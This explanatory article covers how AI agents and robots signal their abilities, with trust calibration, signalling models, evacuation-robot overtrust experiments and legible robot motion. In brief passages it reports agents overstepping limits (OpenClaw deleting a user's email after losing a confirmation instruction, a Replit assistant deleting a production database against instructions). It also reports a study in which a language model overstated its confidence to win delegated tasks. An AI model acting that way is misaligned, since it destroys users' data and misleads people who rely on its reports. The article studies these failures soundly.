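# Designing AI agents whose outward behaviour honestly signals what they can and cannot do

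## What it means for a machine's behaviour to signal its abilities honestly

People who use robots, assistants and software agents can rarely inspect how these systems work, so they judge a system's abilities by how it moves and looks, what it states about itself, how sure it sounds and how it reports a finished job. A capability signal is anything observable about a system that changes what a person believes it can or cannot do. An honest signal tends to make that belief more accurate. The subject began in human-factors research on cockpits and factory controls and borrowed from robotics and the economics of information. It now includes AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions instead of only answering questions.

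In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence group, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her email. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that Yue had tried the workflow on a test inbox for weeks and it had worked. She then connected her real inbox and told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent lost that instruction and began deleting her mail. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the small computer in her home that it ran on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she lost hundreds of messages and quoted her explanation: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks."

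A decision like hers involves three quantities: what the system can do, what it signals, and what the user believes. The agent was unreliable on a real inbox, but weeks of clean runs on the test inbox suggested otherwise, and she believed them. Each clean run was a true fact about the test inbox, yet together they led her to a false conclusion about the real one. So a signal's honesty has to depend on how it changes the user's belief about what the system can do, and a series of true statements can be dishonest by that standard.

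Watching an AI agent succeed at a task once shows that it can do the task, but shows much less about whether it will succeed again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times each on the same general assistance and simulated customer service tasks. Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, but reliability rose only a little. The researchers scored reliability from consistency between runs, robustness to rewording and faults, and how well a model's confidence tracked its success.

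Signals also differ in what they are about. Some concern identity, such as whether the voice on the phone belongs to a person or an AI. Others concern intent, meaning what the system will do next, as when a robot arm swings early towards the cup it is about to pick up. Others concern ability, meaning whether the system will succeed. Evidence of one is poor evidence of another. A robot arm can make its target obvious and still spill the cup, and a chatbot can disclose that it is an AI at the start of every conversation and still give bad tax advice.

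An agent with flawless skill at sorting mail could still have broken Yue's instruction, because the instruction concerned intent. This kind of failure matters more with agents than with simpler tools. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that whoever delegates a loosely worded task also delegates the choice of how to interpret it, which actions to take and how to report the result. Robotics researchers separate intent from ability for a similar reason. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) treat whether people can anticipate a robot's actions and whether they judge its capabilities correctly as separate requirements.

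### Trust calibration

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is on the task at hand. Much of the idea's present form comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It defines calibration as the match between that attitude and what the automation can do.

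Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it leads to misuse. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of capability, which is now commonly called undertrust. It leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

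Their definition concerns an attitude, but the harm comes from behaviour, which does not always match the attitude. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives the example of a worker who thinks an agent is highly accurate but still keeps the task, because it is high-stakes or because she wants the work to be her own. Her reluctance does not show that she has misjudged the agent. Studies that only ask people how much they trust a machine can therefore mislead, and what people do with it is usually better evidence.

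Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Pagliarani and colleagues illustrate poor resolution with a user who trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects 60% or 90% of the time. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right function at the right moment. A user with poor specificity sees a robot grasp objects reliably and assumes that it will also hand them over safely. Yue made this kind of mistake by extending trust earned on one inbox to another.

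### Why more trust is the wrong aim

Lee and See's first recommendation is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". A small calculation shows why. Suppose a successful task is worth 10 to the user, a failure costs 40, and leaving the task undone is worth nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating is worth 10p − 40(1 − p) on average, or 50p − 40, so it is better than leaving the task undone only when p is above 0.8.

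A user who believes that a system is 90% reliable when the true figure is 60% expects to gain 5 per task, so she delegates and loses 10 instead. A second user, who believes that a system is 60% reliable when the true figure is 90%, expects to lose 10, so he does the task himself and misses a gain of 5. Both beliefs are wrong by 30 points, but overtrust does twice as much harm as undertrust because failures are so damaging here. An advertising campaign that raised everyone's trust would help the second user but not the first, and it might harm her by leading her to delegate more tasks.

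Suppose next that half the available agents are 60% reliable and half are 90% reliable, and that they look alike. Delegating to all of them loses an average of 2.5 per task. A user who correctly believes that their average reliability is 75% delegates to none and gets zero. If she could tell the two kinds apart, she would use only the good ones and make 2.5 per task, averaged across the whole pool. Her beliefs were already right on average, but they lacked resolution, meaning they didn't distinguish the good agents from the bad. To provide resolution, a signal has to look different when the system is good than when it is bad.

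The reliability threshold for delegating rises with the loss from a failure. If she reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, and this reduces her loss from a failure from 40 to 5, delegation is worthwhile above 33%. If the loss is 190, it is worthwhile only above 95%. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, noting that one that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. An honest signal therefore has to let the user tell whether the system is above her own threshold, which the designer may not know. Errors in her estimate do no harm if they don't change whether she should delegate. For example, at the original stakes, she is right to delegate to a system that is 85% reliable even if she believes it is 95% reliable.

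Undertrust is still a significant problem. A systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues, cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), found under-reliance more common than over-reliance across studies of people working with AI. Pagliarani and colleagues note that undertrust also perpetuates itself, because people who expect little of a robot use it little and never discover what it can do. They still consider overestimation the worse error in physical settings, where it can lead to contact the user did not anticipate, whereas underestimation leaves a useful machine idle. Experiments on how people come to overtrust robots and software support this concern.

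### When a claim carries information

The simplest remedy would be for the agent to state how likely it is to succeed. Economists have studied for half a century when such a statement deserves belief. In the classic model, from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Applicants in one group are each worth 1 to the employer, and those in the other are each worth 2. Education of level y costs a less productive applicant y and a more productive one y/2, and in the example it does not affect anyone's productivity.

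Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least 1.5, and 1 to everybody else. A less productive applicant would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by getting the education, which is worse than the 1 he can get without it, so he doesn't get it. A more productive applicant nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he does. The employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive therefore turns out to be true, and the same holds for any cut-off between 1 and 2. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart, so the signal is informative in this model because it costs more productive applicants less.

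An agent can say it is 95% sure as easily when this is false as when it is true. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and they can still be informative when the sender and receiver want roughly the same thing. People rightly believe a low-battery light, for example, because nobody gains from a false one. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when interests only partly align, the better-informed sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in. An agent with a mild bias towards getting the job might therefore credibly distinguish "good at this" from "bad at this", but not 83% from 87%. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) cover the extreme case, in which a sender who wants the same action from the receiver whatever the facts can convey nothing.

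An agent that earns a fee for every task it receives can gain by overstating its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a software engineer who hears an agent's stated confidence on each task and either delegates the task or does it herself. She always succeeds when she does the work herself, but the effort is a greater burden to her than the agent's fee. Some agents are honest and others maximise fee income. The paper proves that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If every agent reported truthfully, the engineer would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, so fee-maximising agents could bluff without penalty and would do so.

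They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that ignorance could not explain a false report. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks where its chances were good and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If the two kinds of task are equally common, the agent's chances are good in only about 64% of the cases where it reports high confidence. A user who took the reports at face value gained 68% less than she would have with an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% came from information the reports no longer contained, so she could not have recovered it by being more sceptical. The user in these runs was a mathematical rule and the incentive was explicit, so the figures measure how a reward for delegation can affect a signal, not how often commercial agents bluff.

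A guarantee could make the claim believable, by Spence's logic. On the earlier task, where a failure costs 40, the agent's operator might charge a fee of 5 and promise to pay the user 40 whenever the agent fails. An operator whose agent is 90% reliable expects to pay out 4 per task and keep 1, while one whose agent is 60% reliable expects to pay out 16 and lose 11. Only the operator of the more reliable agent can afford the promise, so the promise is evidence that the agent is reliable, provided somebody can establish that a failure took place and make the operator pay.

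Verification works by removing the opportunity to lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places theories of communication on a spectrum between two extremes, one where people can withhold facts but not falsify them and one where they can lie freely. Between these, lying is possible but carries a penalty. A complete record of an agent's past runs that users can check themselves is near the first extreme, while the claim "I have thoroughly tested this" is near the second. Much of what used to count as evidence has become easier to fake. A tidy, well-formatted report once implied hours of care, but *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) warns that AI systems can now produce defective work that convincingly resembles high-quality work.

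An agent that makes false claims can lose future business, but this threat restrains bluffing less than one might hope. In the model of Arghal and colleagues, an agent bluffs every time if its reputation would survive one failure. If its reputation would not survive, it bluffs more often the more the user trusts it, because a more trusting user forgives more. Reputation therefore restrains the most trusted agents least. The same pressures act on the emerging market in which agents advertise their skills to users and to one another.

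### Where to put the limits

Designers must decide how to convey a system's limits to the people who rely on it. One option is to show those limits through the system's behaviour and presentation, so that a robot visibly strains at a load it cannot lift, or an agent stops and asks when a task is beyond its abilities. Lee and See lean towards this approach. They want automation to show its past performance and intermediate results, and they allow that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve people better than a more capable one they cannot follow. Pagliarani and colleagues go further and propose structured first sessions in which users encounter a robot's limits before using it unsupervised.

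The other answer, which its critics tend to underrate, leaves limits to documentation and to the user's own experience. A manual can state that a tool mishandles dates before 1970, which no gesture or tone of voice could convey. Knowing about a fault in advance also helps. Lee and See cite studies in which people kept relying sensibly on faulty automation because they knew about the fault, and pilots divided their attention better when they knew that a display was imperfect.

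Experience is the weaker part of this answer. An agent that is 60% reliable still completes three tasks in a row about one time in five, so a short trial often makes it look more reliable than it is, and a long trial loses 10 per task at the stakes above. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) summarises research which found that users of multi-purpose AI systems revise their expectations only cautiously from one task to the next, so their early encounters influence them too much. Users also can't learn from failures they don't notice. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about agent failures, the ones participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

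Neither answer solves the problem of incentives, since the company that writes the manual also chooses the robot's face and the agent's tone, and it usually earns more when people rely more on its machines. Experiments can settle the choice between the two answers by testing whether people read a built-in signal correctly, and whether they do so before a failure teaches them the same thing.

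## How people come to trust machines beyond their abilities

In a 1997 article, Parasuraman and Riley gave the names misuse and disuse to the behaviours that overtrust and undertrust lead to. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can cause lapses in monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse is neglect or underuse of it. They also blamed designers and managers for what they called abuse, automating a function without due regard for how people will perform in the job that remains. Someone left only to watch a screen that almost never changes will probably watch it badly, so abuse at the design stage can lead to misuse later.

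Much misuse takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It can cause errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did. It can also cause errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice despite having evidence against it.

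### How overtrust forms

People start to form expectations of a machine before it has shown what it can do. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot's approachable appearance can shape these expectations, and a machine's stated purpose can have the same effect. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) describe their survey of parents about rehabilitation exoskeletons, wearable robotic frames for children with impaired mobility. Most parents expected their children to use the device for activities such as running, jumping or climbing. 62% said they would typically or completely trust the child to handle any risky situation, although the children's average age was under nine. These parents seem to have assumed that a device built for one kind of movement would cope with much riskier ones.

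Fluent writing can also lead people to trust language models too much. A person usually needs some understanding of a subject to explain it clearly, so readers reasonably treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. But a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong, so its fluency does little to help readers tell good answers from bad ones.

Experience can correct these impressions, but mainly when failures follow a pattern that the user can see. Rabanser and colleagues measure something close to this in AI agents with a consistency score. They run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. The first always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so p is either 1 or 0 for each task and the score is 1. The second has an 80% chance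 of success on every task, so its score is about 0.36. A user of the first agent can learn which jobs to keep for herself. A user of the second can infer much less from a success today about the same job tomorrow, even though that success looks the same as one from the first agent.

An agent can also fail at a task it has done before when only the wording of the request changes. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". They also list three public failures by agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments. In one, an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

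Checking an agent's work takes effort, and a string of successes makes that effort look wasteful. Suppose that a failure sets the user back 40 units, as in the earlier example, and that a check sets her back 1 unit and catches every failure. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 1 in 40. A user who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees n runs without a failure can reasonably estimate it at 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. By this estimate, she should stop checking after 39 such runs.

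However, an agent that fails 5% of the time has about a one in seven chance of completing its first 39 tasks without an error. If she then stops checking, she loses an average of 2 per task to save 1. Her reasoning was sensible given what she saw, but because she no longer checks, she may not notice the failures that would change her mind. Parasuraman and Riley list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

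### A robot guide in a staged fire

Paul Robinette and his colleagues at Georgia Tech expected people to abandon a robot that had just failed in front of them. They tested this with a robot controlled by a hidden researcher in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots. In WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said the robot had a red base with four wheels, a lighted sign identifying it as an emergency guide robot, and two arms holding light-up wands.

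Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot to a meeting room in a campus building. They knew that the researchers were testing the robot's ability to guide people, but not that there would be an emergency. For 13 of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot went straight to the room. For the other 13, it first entered the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice.

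While each volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had come in through.

All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it go wrong minutes earlier. That total omits four of the 30 people who started the test. According to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016), two never left the meeting room and the researchers excluded another two. Thirteen is a small group. Even if only 79% of people would follow a robot after seeing such errors, all 13 would do so about one time in twenty. The earlier errors may therefore have reduced people's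 willingness to follow, but probably not by much.

The researchers then tested 16 more volunteers with a robot that behaved worse. Five saw it break down on the way to the meeting room, and an experimenter told them it was broken. Computerworld reported that all five still followed it in the emergency. Five others encountered an immobilised robot. For the last six, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Daily Dot reported that two went into the room and two stayed beside the robot without evacuating.

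Robinette told WUSF that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two stood with it, and three went to the front door. These totals imply that four of the five who met the immobilised robot followed it. A later count by Wagner and colleagues differs by one person. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports the researchers' conclusion that only errors during the emergency itself stopped people from following. Some people still followed the robot despite such errors.

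### Other explanations for the result

Perhaps the volunteers trusted the university rather than the robot, since few people expect a campus experiment to put them in a real fire. The researchers considered this, and also suggested that people might have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it. Their surveys give these explanations some support. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* reports low ratings for realism, and several volunteers dismissed the danger as part of the study. But Wagner and colleagues note that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

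In a separate study, which they also describe, people didn't know they were in an experiment, so they can't have been trying to please the experimenter. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and people on their own did so about 80% of the time when the robot was disguised as a food delivery robot. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. However, opening a door for a robot requires no belief about its abilities, so the study is better evidence of compliance than of overtrust.

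In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues designed a virtual-reality experiment to test whether people follow a robot because they think they have to. Participants first explore a building freely, learn that they may use any visible exit, and lead the robot out themselves. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a simulated shooting begins. It then tries to lead participants towards the gunman and away from exits that other characters are using to escape. For a comparison group, the robot shuts down when the shooting starts, to show what people do without its guidance. The researchers found that participants took the simulated crisis seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier real-world studies, but they did not report how many participants followed the robot.

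There is stronger evidence that many volunteers in the smoke-filled hallway did not realise they had a choice. Few noticed the exit sign, and most concentrated on the robot. According to *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), one cause of misuse is failing to recognise that both an automated and a manual option are available. Wagner and colleagues define trust as requiring people to know that they have an alternative, so they accept that the volunteers' behaviour may not have been trust. When asked afterwards, 81% of the volunteers said that following the robot meant they had trusted it, but they may have inferred this from what they had just done.

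Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a later virtual experiment with a more noticeable alternative to following the robot. Remote participants followed a robot to a meeting room before an emergency began. The robot then offered to guide them to an exit on the right, and some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. In one version the robot led people all the way to the exit, and in the other it pointed them towards a second robot. The table shows the share who followed the robot's guidance in each case.

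| What the participant had seen | Robot leads all the way | Robot points to another robot |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led all the way, an earlier mistake reduced following by 15 points without a crowd and by more than 33 points with a crowd that showed people somewhere else to go. This supports the view that the hallway volunteers lacked a noticeable alternative, although people watching a screen were under much less pressure than people standing in smoke.

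*The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), an earlier online experiment, also found that people were quick to stop using a robot after it failed. Participants had to escape from two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. When the researchers presented the task as an emergency, a single failure reduced the number of decisions to follow the robot by 50%. When they offered a cash bonus for speed instead, the reduction was 30%, and some participants kept using a robot they no longer trusted because they thought it was better than no guide. Being asked before each maze may also have mattered, since the question reminded people that they could refuse, and the volunteers in the hallway were never asked whether they wanted a guide.

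The hallway experiment is good evidence that people will follow a robot they have just watched fail, but much weaker evidence that they believe it is reliable. The difference may not matter much for safety, because a person who follows a robot into a dark room is in danger whatever she believes about it. It matters more to a designer. If people wrongly believe the robot is reliable, the designer could show them what it can't do, but if they don't notice that they could leave another way, the designer would need to make the exit easier to see.

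### When people give up on a machine too soon

People also reject useful machines after seeing them make mistakes. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when the machine would still do better than the person. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say they often occur because designers ignore how rare the real danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one day in 1,000, and a monitor catches 99% of faults but gives a false alarm on 1% of days without one. In 1,000 days it will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but ignoring them is still a mistake if missing a fault costs more than about eleven inspections.

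Robinette told WUSF that people learn to pay little attention to fire alarms because so many are false, but that a robot which comes up to them is harder to ignore. Wagner cites research which found that in a real emergency, the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. People can therefore trust an alarm too little and a robot too much, because their reaction may not depend on how reliable the device is.

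People are sometimes right to abandon a machine after a mistake. In the maze experiment, the robot always performed the same in the second maze as in the first, so people who rejected it after a failure were right. In Wagner's later experiment, the 15-point drop after a mistake looks more like undertrust, because this time the robot was offering to lead people to an exit. How much trust people should withdraw depends on how well one error predicts the next, which they usually can't tell from a single error. Pagliarani and colleagues cite evidence that people's trust also depends on the size of errors and on whether several come in a row, particularly near the end of an interaction.

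### What a signal has to overcome

A signal about a machine's limits has to reach people before they decide whether to rely on it, and preferably just before. Wagner's slides describe virtual evacuations in which a robot took a roundabout route and then tried to win back trust with messages such as "I promise to be a better guide next time." About 23% of participants trusted the robot when the message came straight after the mistake, compared with about 70% when it came as they were choosing an exit. People learn very little from an apology or a promise about whether a robot can find an exit, so good timing can make an uninformative message persuasive. An honest warning would probably benefit from the same timing, but these experiments tested attempts to restore trust, not to reduce it.

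People also have to notice the signal. The exit sign in the hallway was accurate and in plain view, but most volunteers were looking at the robot. Parasuraman and Riley include the visibility of a machine's state indicators among the factors that affect how people monitor it. Silent failures are especially dangerous because nothing draws the user's attention to them. A warning is more likely to be noticed if it comes from something the user is already watching, such as the robot's arms and lights, or the message in which an agent reports that it has finished.

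Finally, the signal has to be strong enough to outweigh a good first impression. Some volunteers said they followed the robot because of its emergency guide sign. An experimenter's statement that the robot was broken did not outweigh the sign for the five who saw it break down. When the robot instead pointed to a dark, obstructed room, the effect was stronger because people could see the error while choosing where to go, but two of the six still went in.

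Robinette and his colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". Perfection is unrealistic, and a robot can only indicate a malfunction that it detects. If it has lost its way and hasn't detected the error, it will point to the wrong exit with the same bright lights and steady arms it would use to point to the right one.

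## Robot motion that reveals the goal early

A robot often can't detect its own errors, but its planning software always contains the goal the robot is moving towards. Intent is therefore easier to signal honestly than ability. Motion is a natural way to signal intent, since the robot has to move anyway and the people working beside it are often watching.

Suppose a robot hand is reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together. If it goes straight there, for much of the way it looks like it is reaching for the left-hand bottle. If it swings out to the right at the start, the path is longer and a little odd, but a person helping to clear the table can tell sooner which bottle to leave alone. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, called the straight reach predictable because it matches what an observer who already knows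 the goal would expect. They called the wide reach legible because it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

A robot that moves as expected also makes its intentions clear when there is only one bottle to reach for, or when the bottles are far apart. When the bottles are close together, the two properties conflict, though roboticists had often assumed that the first ensured the second. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the properties to handwriting. People write carefully when somebody else has to read the result, but nobody expects such careful handwriting in a private diary.

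### How an observer infers the goal

To plan a legible path, the robot needs a model of what an observer will conclude from its movement. The model assumes that people expect efficient movement, an expectation psychologists call the principle of rational action. A cost C measures inefficiency. In most of the experiments, C is based on squared speed added up over time, which is lowest for a straight path at a steady pace. A slightly crooked path wouldn't surprise an observer, so the model gives every path a probability proportional to exp(−C), which falls exponentially as the cost rises.

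By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal G given the path so far is proportional to the prior P(G), which is how likely G seemed before the hand moved, times the probability of seeing this path if G were the goal. To calculate that second probability, each possible path from the start to G is given a weight of exp(−C). The probability is then the total weight of the paths that begin with the observed path, divided by the total weight of all the paths. Adding up infinitely many paths is hard, so Dragan and her colleagues approximate each total by the weight of the path with the lowest C.

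Let V_G(x) be the least cost of getting from position x to G. The paths that begin as observed then have a weight of about exp(−C so far − V_G(now)), and all the paths from the start have a weight of about exp(−V_G(start)). The share is the first quantity divided by the second. The cost so far is the same whichever goal the observer is considering, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. This leaves:

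P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(start) − V_G(now))

The exponent is the progress the hand has made towards G, measured by how much it has reduced the cost of getting there.

Suppose both bottles are equally likely beforehand to be the goal, and the cost of reaching each from the start is 9. Partway along the straight reach, the remaining cost is 5 for the right-hand bottle and 6 for the left-hand one. The hand has made progress of 4 towards the right-hand bottle and 3 towards the left-hand one, so the observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or about 73%. At the same moment on the exaggerated path, the remaining costs are 4 and 7, so the probability is e⁵/(e⁵ + e²), or about 95%. The exaggerated path widens the gap in remaining cost from 1 to 3, which raises the odds from about 2.7:1 to about 20:1.

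### Planning a legible path

An observer benefits most from knowing the goal early, so the legibility score is a weighted average of the probability given to the true goal, with more weight on the beginning:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight is typically f(t) = T − t, where T is the length of the whole movement. Suppose we check the probability at three moments with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A straight reach with probabilities of 55%, 73% and 97% scores 0.68, while an exaggerated one with 80%, 95% and 98% scores 0.88. The two are almost equally clear by the end, so most of the difference comes from the first two moments.

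The planner starts with the cheapest path, stored as a list of points. It calculates how a small shift in each point would change the score, moves the points in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

new path = old path + (1/η) M⁻¹ × gradient of the legibility score

Here η keeps each step small, and M spreads a change at one point to neighbouring points so that the path stays smooth. The method can get stuck on a path that is better than similar ones but may not be the best overall. The optimised path for the two bottles swings out to the right, the kind of exaggeration animators have long used to make a character's intentions clear, although the method has no explicit rule for exaggeration.

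With two goals and this cost, moving the path further from the wrong bottle always raises the score, so the optimiser widens the swing without limit. This happens because the cost of the path so far cancels out of the formula, so the imagined observer never treats a bizarre path as a reason for doubt. She also chooses only between the listed goals, whereas a real person might decide that the robot is broken or has another goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore add a constraint, C ≤ β, which limits the cost of the whole path. They call the permitted range a trust region because the model of the observer is trustworthy only inside it.

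### What people inferred from videos

The 2013 team recruited 432 people online to test whether legible and predictable motion differ in practice. Dragan and Srinivasa report that the team made slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two nearby targets by a more direct or a more exaggerated path. Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated on a seven-point scale how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the target, scoring more for earlier correct answers and nothing for wrong ones.

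The direct path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The exaggerated path scored 6.75 for legibility, compared with 5.73 for the direct one. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure. For HERB, the direct path matched expectations no better than the exaggerated one.

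In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa studied how far a robot should exaggerate its motion. They tested seven paths for a dot, from a straight one to the most exaggerated at β = 320, and obtained 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until β = 40 and then levelled off. It did not fall significantly at β = 320, although they had expected it to. People who saw that path tended to answer either almost at once or near the end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them.

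A follow-up confirmed this with 90 people, who watched only the first half of a path and then named the target. Accuracy and confidence were higher at β = 40 than at 0 or 320, and people who saw the most extreme path were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither target. The value of 40 depends on the layout and on how the researchers measured cost, so a designer would have to find the limit again for each new setting.

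### Working alongside the robot

In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real two-armed robot. Unlike people watching a video, the participants had their own work to do. When the robot reached for a coloured cup, they had to work out which one it was and fetch the ingredients of that colour. Each participant worked with functional, predictable and legible motion, all lasting equally long. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but could wander on the way. The main test was an order for which two cups stood close together.

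Participants identified the cup 33% sooner when the motion was legible than when it was predictable, and 17 of the 18 were faster. This time saving mostly disappeared by the end of the order because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess. Total time was lower for 15 of the 18, but the average difference was not significant. When the cups were further apart, legible motion did not even help participants identify the cup sooner.

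Functional motion was much worse on both measures. However, the researchers had generated several functional paths and chosen the least legible, so the result probably overstates the harm from an ordinary functional path. Some participants also saw intentions in the path's random detours. One said the robot had "tricked me", and a couple rated this version the most intelligent of the three, so motion that nobody designed as a signal still changed what they believed about the robot's abilities.

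Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, concludes that people trust a legible robot more and consider it more capable. In the tea experiment, though, legible motion scored significantly higher than functional motion on trust and perceived capability, but not significantly higher than predictable motion.

Contrary to the theory, the participants also tended to rate the legible path as the one they would have expected. When 16 other people watched the two paths online without having to guess the cup, they chose the predictable path as closer to their expectations about 70% of the time. Being helped by a movement seems to make people judge it as natural. This is a reason to rely more on how quickly people act in such studies than on how they later describe the motion.

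### Which intention to signal

A person meeting a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on and has little use for its destination. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth past a wheeled robot in a corridor two metres wide. The robot's motion signalled its destination, its passing side or nothing. In one version the robot chose its side at random in advance, and in two others it adapted its side to how the person was walking. The table shows how long before their closest approach the person and robot had settled on a comfortable gap, how much of the avoiding the robot did, and how competent people thought it was.

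| What the motion signalled | Gap settled before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing side, adapted to reinforce the side already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person's predicted path | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

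Signalling the destination did no better than signalling nothing. The two ends of a corridor lie in opposite directions, so a robot that drives straight towards one already makes its destination clear, but it is also in the walker's way. The fixed-side version broke local convention about half the time and people still settled on a gap sooner, so the benefit didn't come only from following that convention. But a robot that moves over early also leaves more room, which may explain some of the improvement. Goyal and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effect of the signal from that of the extra space.

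Many people in real corridors are looking at their phones. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing every cost in the observer's formula by a number λ. In the earlier example, an observer with a λ of 3 gives the right-hand bottle a probability of only 73% after seeing the exaggerated path and 58% after seeing the straight reach. An attentive observer would give it 73% after seeing the straight reach. The researchers then tested 45 more people, who answered questions about an audio recording while they walked. The two adaptive versions still settled the gap earlier, 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for no signal. The distracted walkers' ratings of the robot no longer differed between versions, so motion can help people coordinate with a robot even if they don't notice the help.

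### What warehouse workers asked for

Fraune and Knepper did the research for *But Where Are You Going?!* at Amazon, studying robots that move carts among people in its warehouses. They ran focus groups with 24 workers, and one of the researchers worked a shift moving carts. They also interviewed 16 people who were walking around a robot and 11 who worked near or managed a later model called Proteus. In a final study, 20 people acted out how the robots should behave, including two who had taken part in the Proteus interviews.

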